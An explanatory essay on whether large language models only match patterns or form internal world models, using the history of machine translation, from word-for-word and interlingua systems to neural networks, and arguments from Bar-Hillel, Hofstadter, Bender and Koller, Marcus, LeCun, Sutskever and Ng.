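# Pattern Matching or Internal Models: How Current AI Systems Work, and What Machine Translation Shows

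## Background: how machines translate and what the two descriptions mean

Large language models are programs that produce text one small piece at a time, using numbers set by training on very large amounts of existing writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Researchers disagree about what such a program contains after training. Some think it contains only regularities about which pieces of text tend to go together, and answers by recombining them. Others think training also produces structured models of what the text describes, such as the grammar of a language or the state of a board game. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the two camps as starkly polarised, with one researcher seeing real intelligence where another sees a pattern-matching device, and no agreed way in the field to decide between them.

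Translation makes a good test case because the task has stayed the same while the methods have changed, and anyone who reads both languages can judge the result. Engineers began by writing dictionaries and grammar rules (rule-based translation). They then used probabilities of words and phrases, estimated from texts that exist in both languages (statistical translation), and later trained neural networks end to end on translated text (neural translation).

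Machine translation is also an old task. Vauquois (1976), in *Automatic Translation*, recalled that when the first full-time researcher began working on it, hardly anyone used computers for anything but numerical analysis. Today's language models descend from this work. Balashov (2025), in *Translation in the Wild*, points out that translation researchers produced their main components within three years, including the transformer, the network design that most of these models use.

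### One sentence through four designs

*Machine Translation Engines* (1994), a textbook chapter on rule-based systems, translates "Sam likes London" as *Londres plaît à Sam*, roughly "London is pleasing to Sam". French also allows *Sam aime Londres*, with the verb *aimer*, but *plaire* makes London the subject instead of Sam. This change of subject shows how the designs differ.

The simplest design replaces words one by one. The program looks up each English word in a bilingual dictionary, removing endings if necessary (there is no entry for *likes*, so it removes the *s* and tries *like*). It then substitutes the French word, applies a few reordering rules and puts the endings back. If the dictionary pairs *like* with *plaire*, the program translates *Sam likes London* as *Sam plaît Londres*. This is ungrammatical, and the smallest correction, *Sam plaît à Londres*, would mean that London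 likes Sam. A programmer can add a special rule for this verb, but the program has no French grammar to check its output against, and it leaves unchanged any word or structure that no rule covers. It therefore rarely fails to produce output, but at its worst that output is what *Machine Translation Engines* calls "word salad".

Nearly all systems worked this way until the late 1960s, according to Hutchins (1984), in *Methods of Linguistic Analysis in Machine Translation*. The early ones needed enormous word lists, partly because, as *How MT Works* explains, they held *announce*, *announces* and *announced* as separate entries. (The 1994 textbook's name for the design is a "transformer" engine. It has nothing to do with the neural network of the same name.)

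A transfer system works in three stages. First, a parser with an English grammar turns the sentence into a structure: verb *like*, subject *Sam*, object *London*. Next, bilingual rules convert the English structure into a French one. Most of them only swap words, but this verb needs a rule of its own:

*like* (subject: X, object: Y) ↔ *plaire* (subject: Y, object: X)

Finally, a generator uses a French grammar to turn the new structure into a string of words, choosing the form *plaît*, adding *à* and putting everything in French order. Because the generator follows a grammar, its output is far more likely to be well-formed, even where the translation is wrong. This method needs a special rule for every place where the two languages' structures differ.

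The third design removes the bilingual stage by using an interlingua, a representation of meaning that belongs to no particular language. It would describe our sentence by roles, with Sam as the EXPERIENCER (who has the feeling) and London as the THEME (what the feeling is about). These roles are the same whether the sentence uses *like* or *plaire*, so the special rule is unnecessary.

Some interlingua systems added a knowledge base, a store of facts about the things that texts discuss. *Treatment of Meaning in MT Systems* (Nirenburg and Goodman, 1990) describes one such system, KBMT-89. Its analysis programs used a grammar, a lexicon and an ontology, meaning a catalogue of concepts and their relations. Suppose that the sentence before ours was "Sam has read all his novels". Then "London" probably means Jack London, whose name stays *London* in French, while the city is *Londres*. An ontology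 entry recording that people write novels and cities do not would distinguish the writer from the city, which no rule of grammar does. At the time, though, KBMT-89 could not build a complete meaning representation automatically, and a person had to help it through an interactive program.

In the fourth design, nobody writes down any grammar or facts. *Making sense of neural machine translation* (Forcada, 2017) describes the version that was standard then. The network turns each source word into a list of numbers. An encoder combines the list for *Sam* with a starting list, then combines the result with the list for *likes*, and then with the list for *London*. The final list represents the whole sentence. From it, a decoder computes a probability for every word in its French vocabulary as the first word of the translation. It outputs the most likely word, feeds that word back in, and repeats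 until the most likely continuation is an end marker. A well-trained network might well translate our sentence as *Sam aime Londres*.

Forcada gives the example "My flight is delayed", which becomes *Mi vuelo lleva retraso* in Spanish, literally "my flight carries delay". A rule-based system would need an instruction for that idiom. The network produces *lleva* because it is the most probable next word, given the English sentence and the words *Mi vuelo*.

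### The Vauquois triangle

Textbooks arrange the rule-based designs in a diagram named after Bernard Vauquois, the mathematician who led machine translation research in Grenoble from the early 1960s until his death in 1985. The source text is at the bottom left and the target text at the bottom right. A system analyses the sentence more deeply as it moves up the left side, then generates the translation from that analysis as it moves down the right. Kay's *Translation* labels the vertical axis "abstraction". In the version in Neves's *Classical Machine Translation* (2015), the levels run from words through syntactic and semantic structure to the interlingua at the top.

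The horizontal distance at each height represents the work of converting one language into the other. Word-for-word substitution crosses at the base, where the distance is greatest, and transfer crosses partway up. For "Sam likes London", transfer at the level of subjects and objects needs the *like*–*plaire* rule, but transfer at the level of semantic roles does not. The two sides meet at the apex, so no conversion between languages is needed there.

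The interlingua, at the apex, was attractive partly because it requires fewer components. With N languages, a transfer system needs N × (N − 1) transfer components in addition to its analysers and generators, which means 6 for three languages, 20 for five and 72 for nine. An interlingua system needs no transfer components, but it does need a set of concepts that suits every language, which is hard to design. Spanish has one word for an inside corner (*rincón*) and another for an outside corner (*esquina*), so an interlingua that serves Spanish needs two concepts where English has one noun. Japanese has different words for older and younger brothers. If the interlingua also separates them, a program translating "Sam's brother" into French has to determine which brother is meant, even though French doesn't require the distinction.

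Vauquois himself stopped relying only on the upper levels of his triangle. Boitet (1988), in *Bernard Vauquois' contribution to the theory and practice of building MT systems*, records that the Grenoble group first translated through universal grammatical relations and later gave that up. Discarding the surface form also lost the style, and whenever the semantic analysis failed, the system produced no translation. The group's later systems kept several levels of analysis in one structure and fell back to a lower level when a higher one failed. Real systems therefore did not work at a single level of the triangle, and Nirenburg and Goodman warn that the familiar diagram is a "visual slogan" that hides most of the detail. A neural network has no assigned level, since its designers never specify an intermediate level of analysis. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces one.

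### How a large language model produces text

A language model works much like the decoder described above but has no separate encoder. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that starts out the same wherever the token appears. Forcada compares such a list to coordinates in a room. Just as three numbers can locate a light bulb, a few hundred can locate a word, with similar words ending up close together.

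These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The basic operation inside a layer is simple. A unit takes numbers x₁, x₂, … from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, and adds a constant:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

It then applies a fixed function to the result, such as one that keeps y if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. Transformers add an operation called attention, which updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a large weight between *it* and *class* can carry information about the class into the vector for *it*. After many layers, each vector reflects both the token and its context.

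The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token in its list, given the text so far: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", the token *be* should get a high probability. The program picks a likely token, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

Training sets the weights. The model computes its probabilities for a passage of real text, and a loss function scores how badly it did. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.20, the usual loss, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is about 1.61. An algorithm then shifts all the weights very slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. If the probability rises to 0.25, the loss falls to about 1.39. Repeating this process over as many as trillions of words produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Further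 training on sample conversations and human rankings of answers turns it into an assistant.

Balashov compares two kinds of network. A dedicated translation network learns from pairs of sentences, and its loss measures the distance between its output and a reference translation. A language model learns from whatever text its developers collected, perhaps 3 to 10 per cent of it in languages other than English. Nobody gives the model a grammar at any stage, and developers don't train it mainly to translate. Some of the text does contain translations, for example in language textbooks or in abstracts printed in two languages, but no signal in this first stage of training marks one sentence as the translation of another. To get a French translation, a user types an instruction to translate, and the model continues the text.

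### What each description claims

From here on, pattern matching means producing output from regularities in past examples, without representing what generated those examples. This is more than memorising. Millière and Buckner discuss Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up its replies in a database of every possible conversation. They conclude that language models are not literally Blockheads, since the models produce text that is nowhere in their training data. The serious version of the claim that models match patterns is that they interpolate. They do well on cases close enough to their examples and become unreliable on unfamiliar input, meaning input that differs from the training data in a way that matters for the task.

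An internal model is a representation inside a system whose parts correspond to parts of some domain and which the system uses to produce its output. As Millière and Buckner summarise them, philosophers require that the internal state reliably carry information about what it represents, and that this information guide what the system does. For example, the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" has to be *are* because *keys* is plural, although the nearest noun is singular. Suppose a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activity, can tell whether the subject is plural. That meets only the first requirement, because the network might not use the information. To test the second, an experimenter makes an intervention, changing that activity to see whether the verb changes as predicted. Representations must also be able to be wrong. If the network writes *are*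 after a singular subject, and its internal state was the one that normally goes with plurals, it is reasonable to say that it misrepresented the subject.

An explicit model is an internal model written down in symbols that people can read and edit. The transfer system's French grammar and the catalogue of concepts in KBMT-89 are both examples.

A world model is an internal model of states of affairs and how they change, as opposed to a model of sentences. Yorick Wilks, a computer scientist who worked on translation for decades, gave an example in the mid-1990s debate that Knoblock printed in *Statistical versus knowledge-based machine translation*: "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall." English grammar allows *several* to mean either the soldiers or the women, but readers take it to mean the women because they know what shooting does to people. A translator into Spanish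 must choose between *varias* for the women and *varios* for the soldiers.

Output alone rarely settles which description is right. For example, after a sentence about novels, a network translating Jack London's surname into French may write *London* rather than *Londres*, the French name for the city. It could produce the same French either because it represents a person who wrote books or only because it has learned that the untranslated spelling tends to appear near the word for novels.

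### Three contrasts that get merged

Arguments about rules and networks often conflate three distinctions. The first is whether people wrote a system's contents by hand or the system learned them. The second is whether a person can inspect and correct those contents. The third is whether the contents correspond to surface patterns in word sequences or to the structure underlying the words.

In practice, whether a system was learned from data does not determine whether people can read it. Statistical translation used tables of phrase pairs and their probabilities, which a program learned from bilingual text but anyone could read. Wilks reports that the IBM group behind the method came to argue that programs could also extract dictionaries and grammar rules from data, which would be learned, readable and structural. Hand-written systems can also be hard to read. *Machine Translation Engines*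 observes that word-for-word systems are hard to understand and extend because so many rules interact, and the French analyser that Boitet describes ran to 18,000 lines of specialised code.

| Design | Hand-written or learned | Readable or not | Surface regularity or underlying structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word substitution | Hand-written | Readable rule by rule, hard to follow as a whole | Mostly surface: words and local order |
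| Transfer | Hand-written | Readable | Structure of sentences |
| Interlingua with knowledge base | Hand-written | Readable | Structure of sentences, plus part of the subject matter |
| Network that predicts text | Learned | Mostly unreadable without special methods | In dispute |

People argue about the bottom right cell, and the two cells to its left do not settle it. A network learned its weights from text, and nobody can read them directly, but neither fact determines what the weights correspond to. The training objective does not determine this either. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring "all it does is predict tokens" from "developers trained it to predict tokens".

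### Explicit grammar, almost no world model

The last column of the table is complicated because both sentences and the world they describe have an underlying structure. Most rule-based translators modelled only the structure of sentences. Boitet says that in the first two generations of systems, which were word-for-word programs and then transfer and early interlingua designs, the computer had no explicit representation of the domain the texts were about. He compares these systems to compilers, which turn code in one programming language into equivalent code in another. A compiler preserves what the code computes without identifying what that is. Similarly, these translators changed the form of a text and aimed to leave its content unchanged. Nirenburg and Goodman, who wanted more than that, complained that transfer systems recognised meaning but represented it only as words of the target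 language.

*Machine Translation Engines* reprints an example of this gap from a small commercial system. A German travel bulletin warned holidaymakers about pollution that might spoil their *Badespaß*, the fun of bathing. The English version told them to expect "impairments of the bath joke". The program had found a legitimate dictionary meaning for each half of the word, but *Spaß* can mean either "fun" or "joke", and the program contained no information about beaches to help it choose between them.

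There were partial exceptions. Dictionaries often attached simple semantic features to words, which added a little knowledge about the things the words name. Vauquois wanted these features kept simple because elaborate ones made the dictionaries inconsistent. TITUS, a system at the French textile institute, translated through a vocabulary of language-independent concepts. Boitet explains that it could do this because it handled only textile abstracts written in a strictly controlled, unambiguous form of language. Even so, a list of concepts falls well short of a model of how situations change.

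No working system in that period had a knowledge base large enough for general translation. Wilks wrote that AI researchers had called for such knowledge bases since the mid-1970s and had delivered "only plausible examples". The best performer on new text was still Systran, a descendant of the Georgetown project of the 1950s. Wilks said that its engineers, coding by hand over thirty years, had built the large knowledge base that AI researchers had wanted all along, but that stretches the term. In the same debate, Sergei Nirenburg said that the best commercial systems held huge hand-made dictionaries and grammars and a great many specialised translation routines. These are explicit, but they are mostly about words. A critic who says that language models lack the world model that rule-based systems had is therefore describing something that hardly any rule-based translator had.

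## The view that current AI matches patterns and lacks a model of the world

In 1960, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and a central figure in early machine translation, complained that translation programs, which then ran on dictionaries and hand-written rules, lacked knowledge of the world. Later critics made the same complaint about neural translation and then about large language models. The critics disagree about what is missing and how engineers might supply it.

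### Bar-Hillel's box

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, asked how a program would translate "The box was in the pen." In his story, little John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it there. *Pen* can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into French has to pick one, because *plume* covers only the writing instrument. Readers pick the playpen at once. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so. His argument runs as follows:

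1. Readers choose the playpen because they know the relative sizes of writing pens, toy boxes and playpens.
2. The surrounding words don't supply those sizes, however many of them a program takes into account.
3. To translate such sentences as well as a person does, a program therefore needs the knowledge itself. A special rule for *pen* would only fail on the next example.
4. Nobody can give a program all the knowledge of this kind that it would need.
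5. Fully automatic translation of human quality is therefore out of reach for the foreseeable future.

Colleagues usually objected to the fourth step, asking why engineers could not add the missing facts. Bar-Hillel replied that the program would then need a "universal encyclopedia", and that even that would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. He accepted that a machine might one day make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for such a machine.

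The second step was a reply to Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver suggested that a program could settle the meaning of any word by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. He illustrated the difficulty with two sentences, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen." A program that chooses a sense from the neighbouring words finds *inkstand* in both sentences and chooses the writing pen each time, which is wrong for the second.

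Learning from data casts doubt on the fourth step, because Bar-Hillel assumed that people would have to supply the facts. A network trained on a large share of everything ever written has processed many sentences about toys, boxes and playpens, and nobody had to list their sizes. The network also draws on millions of other documents, whereas Weaver proposed using extra words from the document being translated. The network may have learned only that toy boxes and playpens are mentioned together, and researchers now test current systems on sentences of this kind to find out. But learning from data does not weaken the claim that a translator needs the knowledge, whatever its source.

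Sergei Nirenburg, whose group built translators around a store of world knowledge, accepted that nobody could complete the encyclopedia but argued in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation* (1996) that an incomplete world model can still be useful. That is a good reason to build one, but it doesn't answer Bar-Hillel, who was arguing against translation with no human in the process. He was ready to believe that whole scientific articles might contain no sentence like the one about the pen, but as long as some did, a person would still have to check the output. Nirenburg also quotes Bar-Hillel limiting a similar claim to "present day machines" and adding that the situation might soon change, so Bar-Hillel was less certain about the distant future than the word "imaginable" suggests.

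### Hofstadter on Google Translate

By 2018 Google Translate ran on a neural network, and Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, tried it on passages in several languages. Hofstadter (2018), *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, includes a remark about a couple: "In their house, everything comes in pairs." It then lists his car and her car, his towels and her towels, and a library for each. In French the word for *his* or *her* agrees with the thing owned, so *sa voiture* can mean either person's car. Google Translate produced "Il y a sa voiture et sa voiture, ses serviettes et ses serviettes", which doesn't distinguish his things from hers. French can make the distinction by adding *à lui* (his) or *à elle* (hers).

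Hofstadter's explanation was that people know about couples, rivalry and embroidered towels, whereas the program had only strings of letters. The statistics in its network "merely relate words to other words, not to ideas". When a friend asked whether a database a million or a billion times larger would solve the problem, Hofstadter thought it would not, because more text would not give the program ideas. He regards the brain as a machine and saw no barrier in principle to machines understanding, though he thought success was extremely far away. *Can artificial intelligence reach human thought?*, published in 2023, makes the same claim about translation, that a computer can discover that *king* and *queen* are related in the same way as *husband* and *wife* without understanding any of the four.

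The towels are weaker evidence for this than the box in the pen. English marks the contrast with *his* and *her*, so a fairly simple rule could preserve it without any knowledge of marriage. Hofstadter's Chinese passage, from Yang Jiang's memoir of her life with the novelist Qian Zhongshu, gives his argument better support. Yang writes that her husband still supervised graduate students, but the program's translation says that he was a graduate student. Because his given name contains the character for "book", the program translated a line in which he speaks to her anxiously as "the book of fear in the book said to me". A reader following the story knows that a man is speaking, although a better list of names would also have fixed that error.

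The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit argued in *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) that Hofstadter was using the wrong standard. He wrote that aircraft fly without flapping their wings, and that a translation should be judged by how good it is. He added that he could translate a passage about war without having been in a war. A reader answered that Hofstadter was asking how intelligent the translator is, where intelligence means making analogies and having fluid concepts. Shallit found this too vague to test.

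Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese, objected in *Don't blame Google Translate* (Mair, 2018) that no sensible person expects a machine to equal a skilled translator, and that the gist of a text is worth having. He also translated the Yang passage. Where Hofstadter had written "South Study special aide", Mair suspected a term from the imperial bureaucracy, looked it up, and wrote "the emperor's literary aide". So Hofstadter had ideas but lacked a fact that belongs in the universal encyclopedia.

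A doctoral student in language processing raised the objection that bears most directly on internal models, in a comment under Mair's post. He pointed out that Google's researchers had been trying to represent the meaning of whole sentences, and that Hofstadter's explanations of particular errors could only be guesses. Hofstadter had inferred that the network contained no ideas because its output was bad and because he believed nobody had tried to put any in. But a network with a poor internal model can also produce bad output, and the designers' aims do not determine what training produces.

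The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related point about Hofstadter's older thesis that intelligence depends on self-reference. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) observes that nobody built self-reference into current language models, yet they discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people do. That ability was a by-product of training. This doesn't show that training also produced a model of the physical world, but the fact that nobody built something in is now only weak evidence that it is absent.

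Hofstadter's own position has shifted since 2018. In a 2023 interview, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), he described his distress at seeing some of his core beliefs collapse. By late 2025 he was dismissive again, at least about machine consciousness. In a letter that Marcus published in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he told a correspondent that the chatbot passages he kept receiving were glib word-play, and that people are too ready to find a mind behind fluent text. In May 2026 he published a paper in a Royal Society journal in which he grants language models some meaning, "albeit only to a limited degree, so far", as quoted in *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*, by the blogger kwnorton. His criterion is that words refer to things when they "act like" those things. He is now judging meaning by performance,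 which is much closer to Shallit's position than to his own in 2018.

Others still reject that criterion. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that engineers build these systems to show the signs by which people recognise intelligence, so using those signs as evidence of intelligence is circular. This worry is reasonable for conversation but has less force for translation, where a correct French sentence is itself the goal rather than a sign of something else.

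### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known philosophical argument for this view in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them. What speakers intend to communicate concerns things outside language, such as the window that someone asks a friend to open.

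In their story, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. Eventually it can predict how the second islander will answer the first, so it cuts the cable and sends the answers itself. This works for small talk. Then the first islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks her friend to build one and tell her how it works. The octopus can send back something encouraging, but it doesn't know what *coconut* or *rope* refers to and cannot build anything. Finally, she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what to do with only some sticks, and the octopus cannot give her a useful answer.

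The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning connects expressions with something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only expressions.
3. Even a perfect detector of patterns cannot work out such a connection from the expressions alone.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They allow that a system with other data, such as images tied to the text, might do better. Their original argument therefore does not cover the many assistants that developers now train on images as well as text. It does cover a translation network trained on sentence pairs, because the second language only adds more form.

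Many philosophers would dispute the first premise. *The embodied mind extended*, an article about human language, not AI, describes a widespread view that meaning depends on practice. On this view, people who have never seen a fawn can still talk about fawns if they use the word as their community does, because they can rely on others in the community who have seen one. Durt, Froese and Fuchs apply a similar idea to language models, and so reject part of the octopus argument. They hold that much of meaning lies in common patterns of language use, which a model can learn, and they conclude that a model's fluency is no reason to credit it with mental capacities.

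People who have never seen a fawn can still learn the word from others, but the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad replies that someone in the community must have seen one. In *Language writ large*, his exchange with GPT-4 about meaning, he argues that people can learn a word from a definition only if they already understand the words in the definition, so some words must get their meaning from direct experience. Whether this counts against a language model depends on whether it can rely on the experience of the people who wrote its training text, as someone who has never seen a fawn relies on people who have.

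*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words have literal meaning only if the right kind of intention lies behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. It rejects the replies that deferring to the community could take the place of intentions and that relations among concepts are enough for meaning. It also accepts that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the output. A translation could therefore be accurate and useful but meaningless in this sense, so the argument does not predict that translations will contain errors.

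The octopus story makes a stronger claim, because the octopus gets caught. That claim depends on the third premise and can be tested against evidence. The octopus had only the messages of two people. A language model has text by millions of people describing the world from many angles, and what they write reflects regularities in the world. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) reports that language models can recover meaning from structural patterns in text, and it treats pattern matching as a key ingredient of intelligence rather than an alternative to it. This makes it less plausible that form reveals nothing about meaning, but it doesn't show how much meaning models can recover when the text describes something new to them, as the catapult was to the octopus.

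Bender has not softened. In *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she describes chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text.

### What the critics would build instead

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks current AI lacks a cognitive model. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) describes this as an internal record of particular things, their properties and their relations, which a system updates as events occur. For Bar-Hillel's sentence, the record would contain a box and a pen, the size of each, and the fact that one is inside the other. Writing this in symbols is attractive because the rules can then be general. A rule that a container must be larger than its contents applies to every pair of objects, including pairs that no training text mentions.

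In a 2025 essay, Marcus used chess to argue that generative AI fails to form robust models of the world. Language models can recite the rules and were trained on countless recorded games, yet they sometimes make illegal moves. An ordinary chess program doesn't, because it keeps an explicit record of the board. Marcus's remedy is to use world models together with neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbols and rules. He repeats this proposal in *Sir Demis Hassabis becomes the latest to say that ChatGPT is a dead-end*. A reader commenting under that post raises the obvious objection that symbolic AI ran into intractable problems when it tried to model the world. A chessboard has only 64 squares and a short list of rules, but Bar-Hillel's difficulty was with representing knowledge about the rest of the world.

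Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, agrees that language models lack an adequate world model but would not write one by hand. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains that he wants networks to learn one from sights and sounds as well as words. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses its input into a more abstract description, discards unneeded detail, and predicts at that level instead of predicting the next word or pixel. A second system would act, learn from the consequences and apply the lessons elsewhere. Meta built a version called V-JEPA 2, and a robot running on it moved objects it had never seen on command.

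Before leaving Meta in 2025, LeCun said that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. His new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build world models that predict the results of actions. In September 2026 the French magazine *Alliancy* reported that he still considered language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

Marcus and LeCun therefore agree that a system needs a model of the structure underneath the words, but they disagree about whether people should be able to read that model. If LeCun's networks succeed, their model of the world will be as hard to inspect as a language model is now. A weakness in both men's evidence is that neither has yet shown a general system that does better than language models at the tasks where language models are strong. Transformer points out that scaling still works and that there is little hard evidence it will soon stop.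 The same article notes that learning from experience can also take a lot of data. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, while the article's author needed 50 supervised hours for a driving licence.

### What the view predicts

A system that relies on which words usually go together should fail when the usual association conflicts with the facts. Bar-Hillel described how this would happen in technical translation. Suppose a Russian word nearly always has the same English equivalent in chemistry papers, and a program's glossary lists only that one. In the rare paper where the word means something else, the program will still use the usual equivalent. The English will make sense, so an editor will have no reason to suspect an error. The view therefore predicts fluent errors that are hard to notice, unlike the jumbled output of the earliest programs.

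Hofstadter's 2026 paper, as kwnorton reports it, describes a model that explained sensibly how to stack a book, a laptop, nine eggs, a bottle and a nail, and then added that the sharp tip of the upright nail would stop it rolling off. The complexity scientist Melanie Mitchell gave another model a similar problem, and it proposed balancing a full glass of water on a marshmallow. Hofstadter writes that such blunders revive his doubts about whether the models have concepts at all. But a system with a patchy world model would also be expected to make them, so single blunders can't show whether a system has a bad world model or none.

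A better test changes the facts but keeps most of the words. Bar-Hillel conceded that his paragraph might come from a fairy tale. If an earlier sentence had shrunk the box to the size of a grain of rice, a careful reader would no longer be sure that "pen" meant a playpen. A system that keeps track of sizes should also become less sure, while one that has merely linked toy boxes with playpens should be as sure as before. Researchers have applied the same idea to street maps by closing roads on the routes a network usually takes.

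The other prediction is that more data alone will correct familiar examples of these failures but not new ones of the same type. Bar-Hillel warned that early progress could mislead people. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible renderings, and a program might cut these to about eighty by settling every word except four that have three renderings each (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). People would then conclude that the work was nearly finished, but he thought the remainder would take many times the effort already spent, and that a few per cent could never be solved.

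As informal evidence on the other side, a commenter in *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* tried several of Hofstadter's earlier trick questions on GPT-4 and reported that it got them right. A handful of published questions is too few to show whether the model had gained a general ability. The evidence would be stronger if errors on newly written sentences with misleading wording fell steadily to human level while developers added text and changed nothing else. But developers have changed nearly everything else since 2018, including the network's design and training tasks, so the improvement since Hofstadter's essay does not by itself refute his claim about bigger databases.

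## The view that learning to predict text builds internal models

Some of the people who built today's networks think a network that becomes good enough at predicting text will form, as a by-product, a model of what the text is about. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist when it released GPT-4, has argued for this at length. Two other leading researchers, Andrew Ng and Geoffrey Hinton, share his conclusion. Hofstadter took roughly the opposite view when he told his friend that a far larger database would not give a translation program ideas.

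### The culprit's name

According to this view, text contains evidence about the world because what people write depends on facts such as the size of a box or a murderer's motive. A program can predict some words just by learning which words tend to occur together, for instance that *once upon a* usually precedes *time*. But there are far too many possible sentences to store a separate regularity for each, and the next word often depends on something that the earlier words imply without stating. Beyond some point, the most efficient way to predict better is to represent the facts and work out the words from them. Training rewards better prediction however the network achieves it, so it should favour networks that contain such representations.

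The day after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Sutskever gave Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters (transcribed in Alan Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together, promises to reveal who committed the crime, and says "that person's name is". A network has to predict the next word. Sutskever argued that it can get better at this only by getting better at following the story.

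Training would reward a network for working out the culprit from the clues. Suppose there are eight suspects. A network that gives each of them a probability of 1/8 has a loss of about 2.08 on the culprit's name, again using the natural logarithm. If it works out the answer and gives the right name a probability of 0.9, its loss is about 0.11.

Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" and thinks it carries more than people expect. He said that networks trained only on text can tell that red is more like orange than like blue, although they have never received any visual input. Information about colour comes through text slowly, but a network can learn from trillions of words, while he estimated that a person hears one or two billion in a lifetime. He therefore thinks that a great deal of text can make up for missing images.

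This directly challenges Bender and Koller's thought experiment, in which an octopus could not get from words to anything outside them. The colour example supports Sutskever's view about structure, because the similarities among the network's colour words match those among colours. It does not meet Harnad's requirement that some words get their meaning from direct experience, because a network could have the whole pattern of similarities without anything that connects *red* to the look of a tomato.

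### Prediction as compression

Sutskever traces his confidence to an idea from OpenAI's early days, when nobody knew how to make a network learn much from data without labels. He believed that a program that compressed data well enough would have to "extract all the hidden secrets" in it. One early result encouraged him. OpenAI trained a small network, of a type older than the transformer, to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The researchers found a single unit in the network whose activity corresponded to whether the review was favourable. The network had been trained without sentiment labels, but a review's sentiment affects many of the words that follow.

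Prediction and compression are closely linked. If two computers run the same predictor, one can send the other a text by sending only the information that the predictor lacks. A token to which the predictor gave probability p costs about −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for 1/8. This is the training loss in different units, so a lower loss means a shorter message. The receiver also needs the predictor, and its size counts towards the total:

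total size = size of predictor + sum of −log₂ p over all the tokens

A file that lists every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, such as "37 + 48 = 85", contains 10,000 sums, with answers from 0 to 198. Counting only prediction loss on the answers, three predictors compare as follows.

| Predictor | Size of predictor | Cost of the answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats all 199 possible answers as equally likely | Almost nothing | 10,000 × 7.64 bits | About 76,400 bits |
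| Stores a table of answers | 10,000 × 8 bits | 0 | 80,000 bits |
| Adds column by column and carries | Roughly 2,000 bits | 0 | Roughly 2,000 bits |

The figure for the rule allows 500 bits for the hundred one-digit sums and 1,500 for instructions about carrying. The table predicts perfectly but saves nothing, because it moves the answers from the message into the predictor. For numbers up to 999, the table would need a million entries of 11 bits each, while the rule would stay the same size. The rule also gives correct answers to sums that were never in the file. Here, the rule both compresses well and works on new cases because it captures how the answers arise.

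### Ng, Hinton and the room that translates

In *Does AI Understand the World?*, Ng is more cautious about the word "understand". He writes that the question is philosophical because no widely accepted test for understanding exists. He still believes that language models build complex enough models of the world for him to say that they understand it "to some extent". He reports that he and Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who taught Sutskever at Toronto, agreed on this in a recorded conversation.

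Ng's main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small network trained on lists of moves in a board game, whose internal activity turned out to encode the position on the board. He also notes that a model trained to follow instructions in English will then follow them in other languages, which he finds hard to explain unless the model understands the world. This could also happen if the model represents requests in a similar way whatever the language. It would then have an internal model of something about language, which might include very little about the world.

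In Ng's version of John Searle's Chinese Room, an English speaker who knows no Chinese translates Chinese notes into English by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that a computer, like this person, only appears to understand. A common reply is that the whole system of person, rulebook and paper may understand even though no part does. Ng points out that no single neuron in his own brain understands machine learning. On this reply, the person's lack of understanding doesn't prove that the system lacks it, but that doesn't show that any particular system understands. Whether the room translates by pattern matching or with a world model depends largely on the rulebook. Looking up paired sentences would be pattern matching, while a book with instructions for keeping track of boxes, pens and their sizes would contain a world model.

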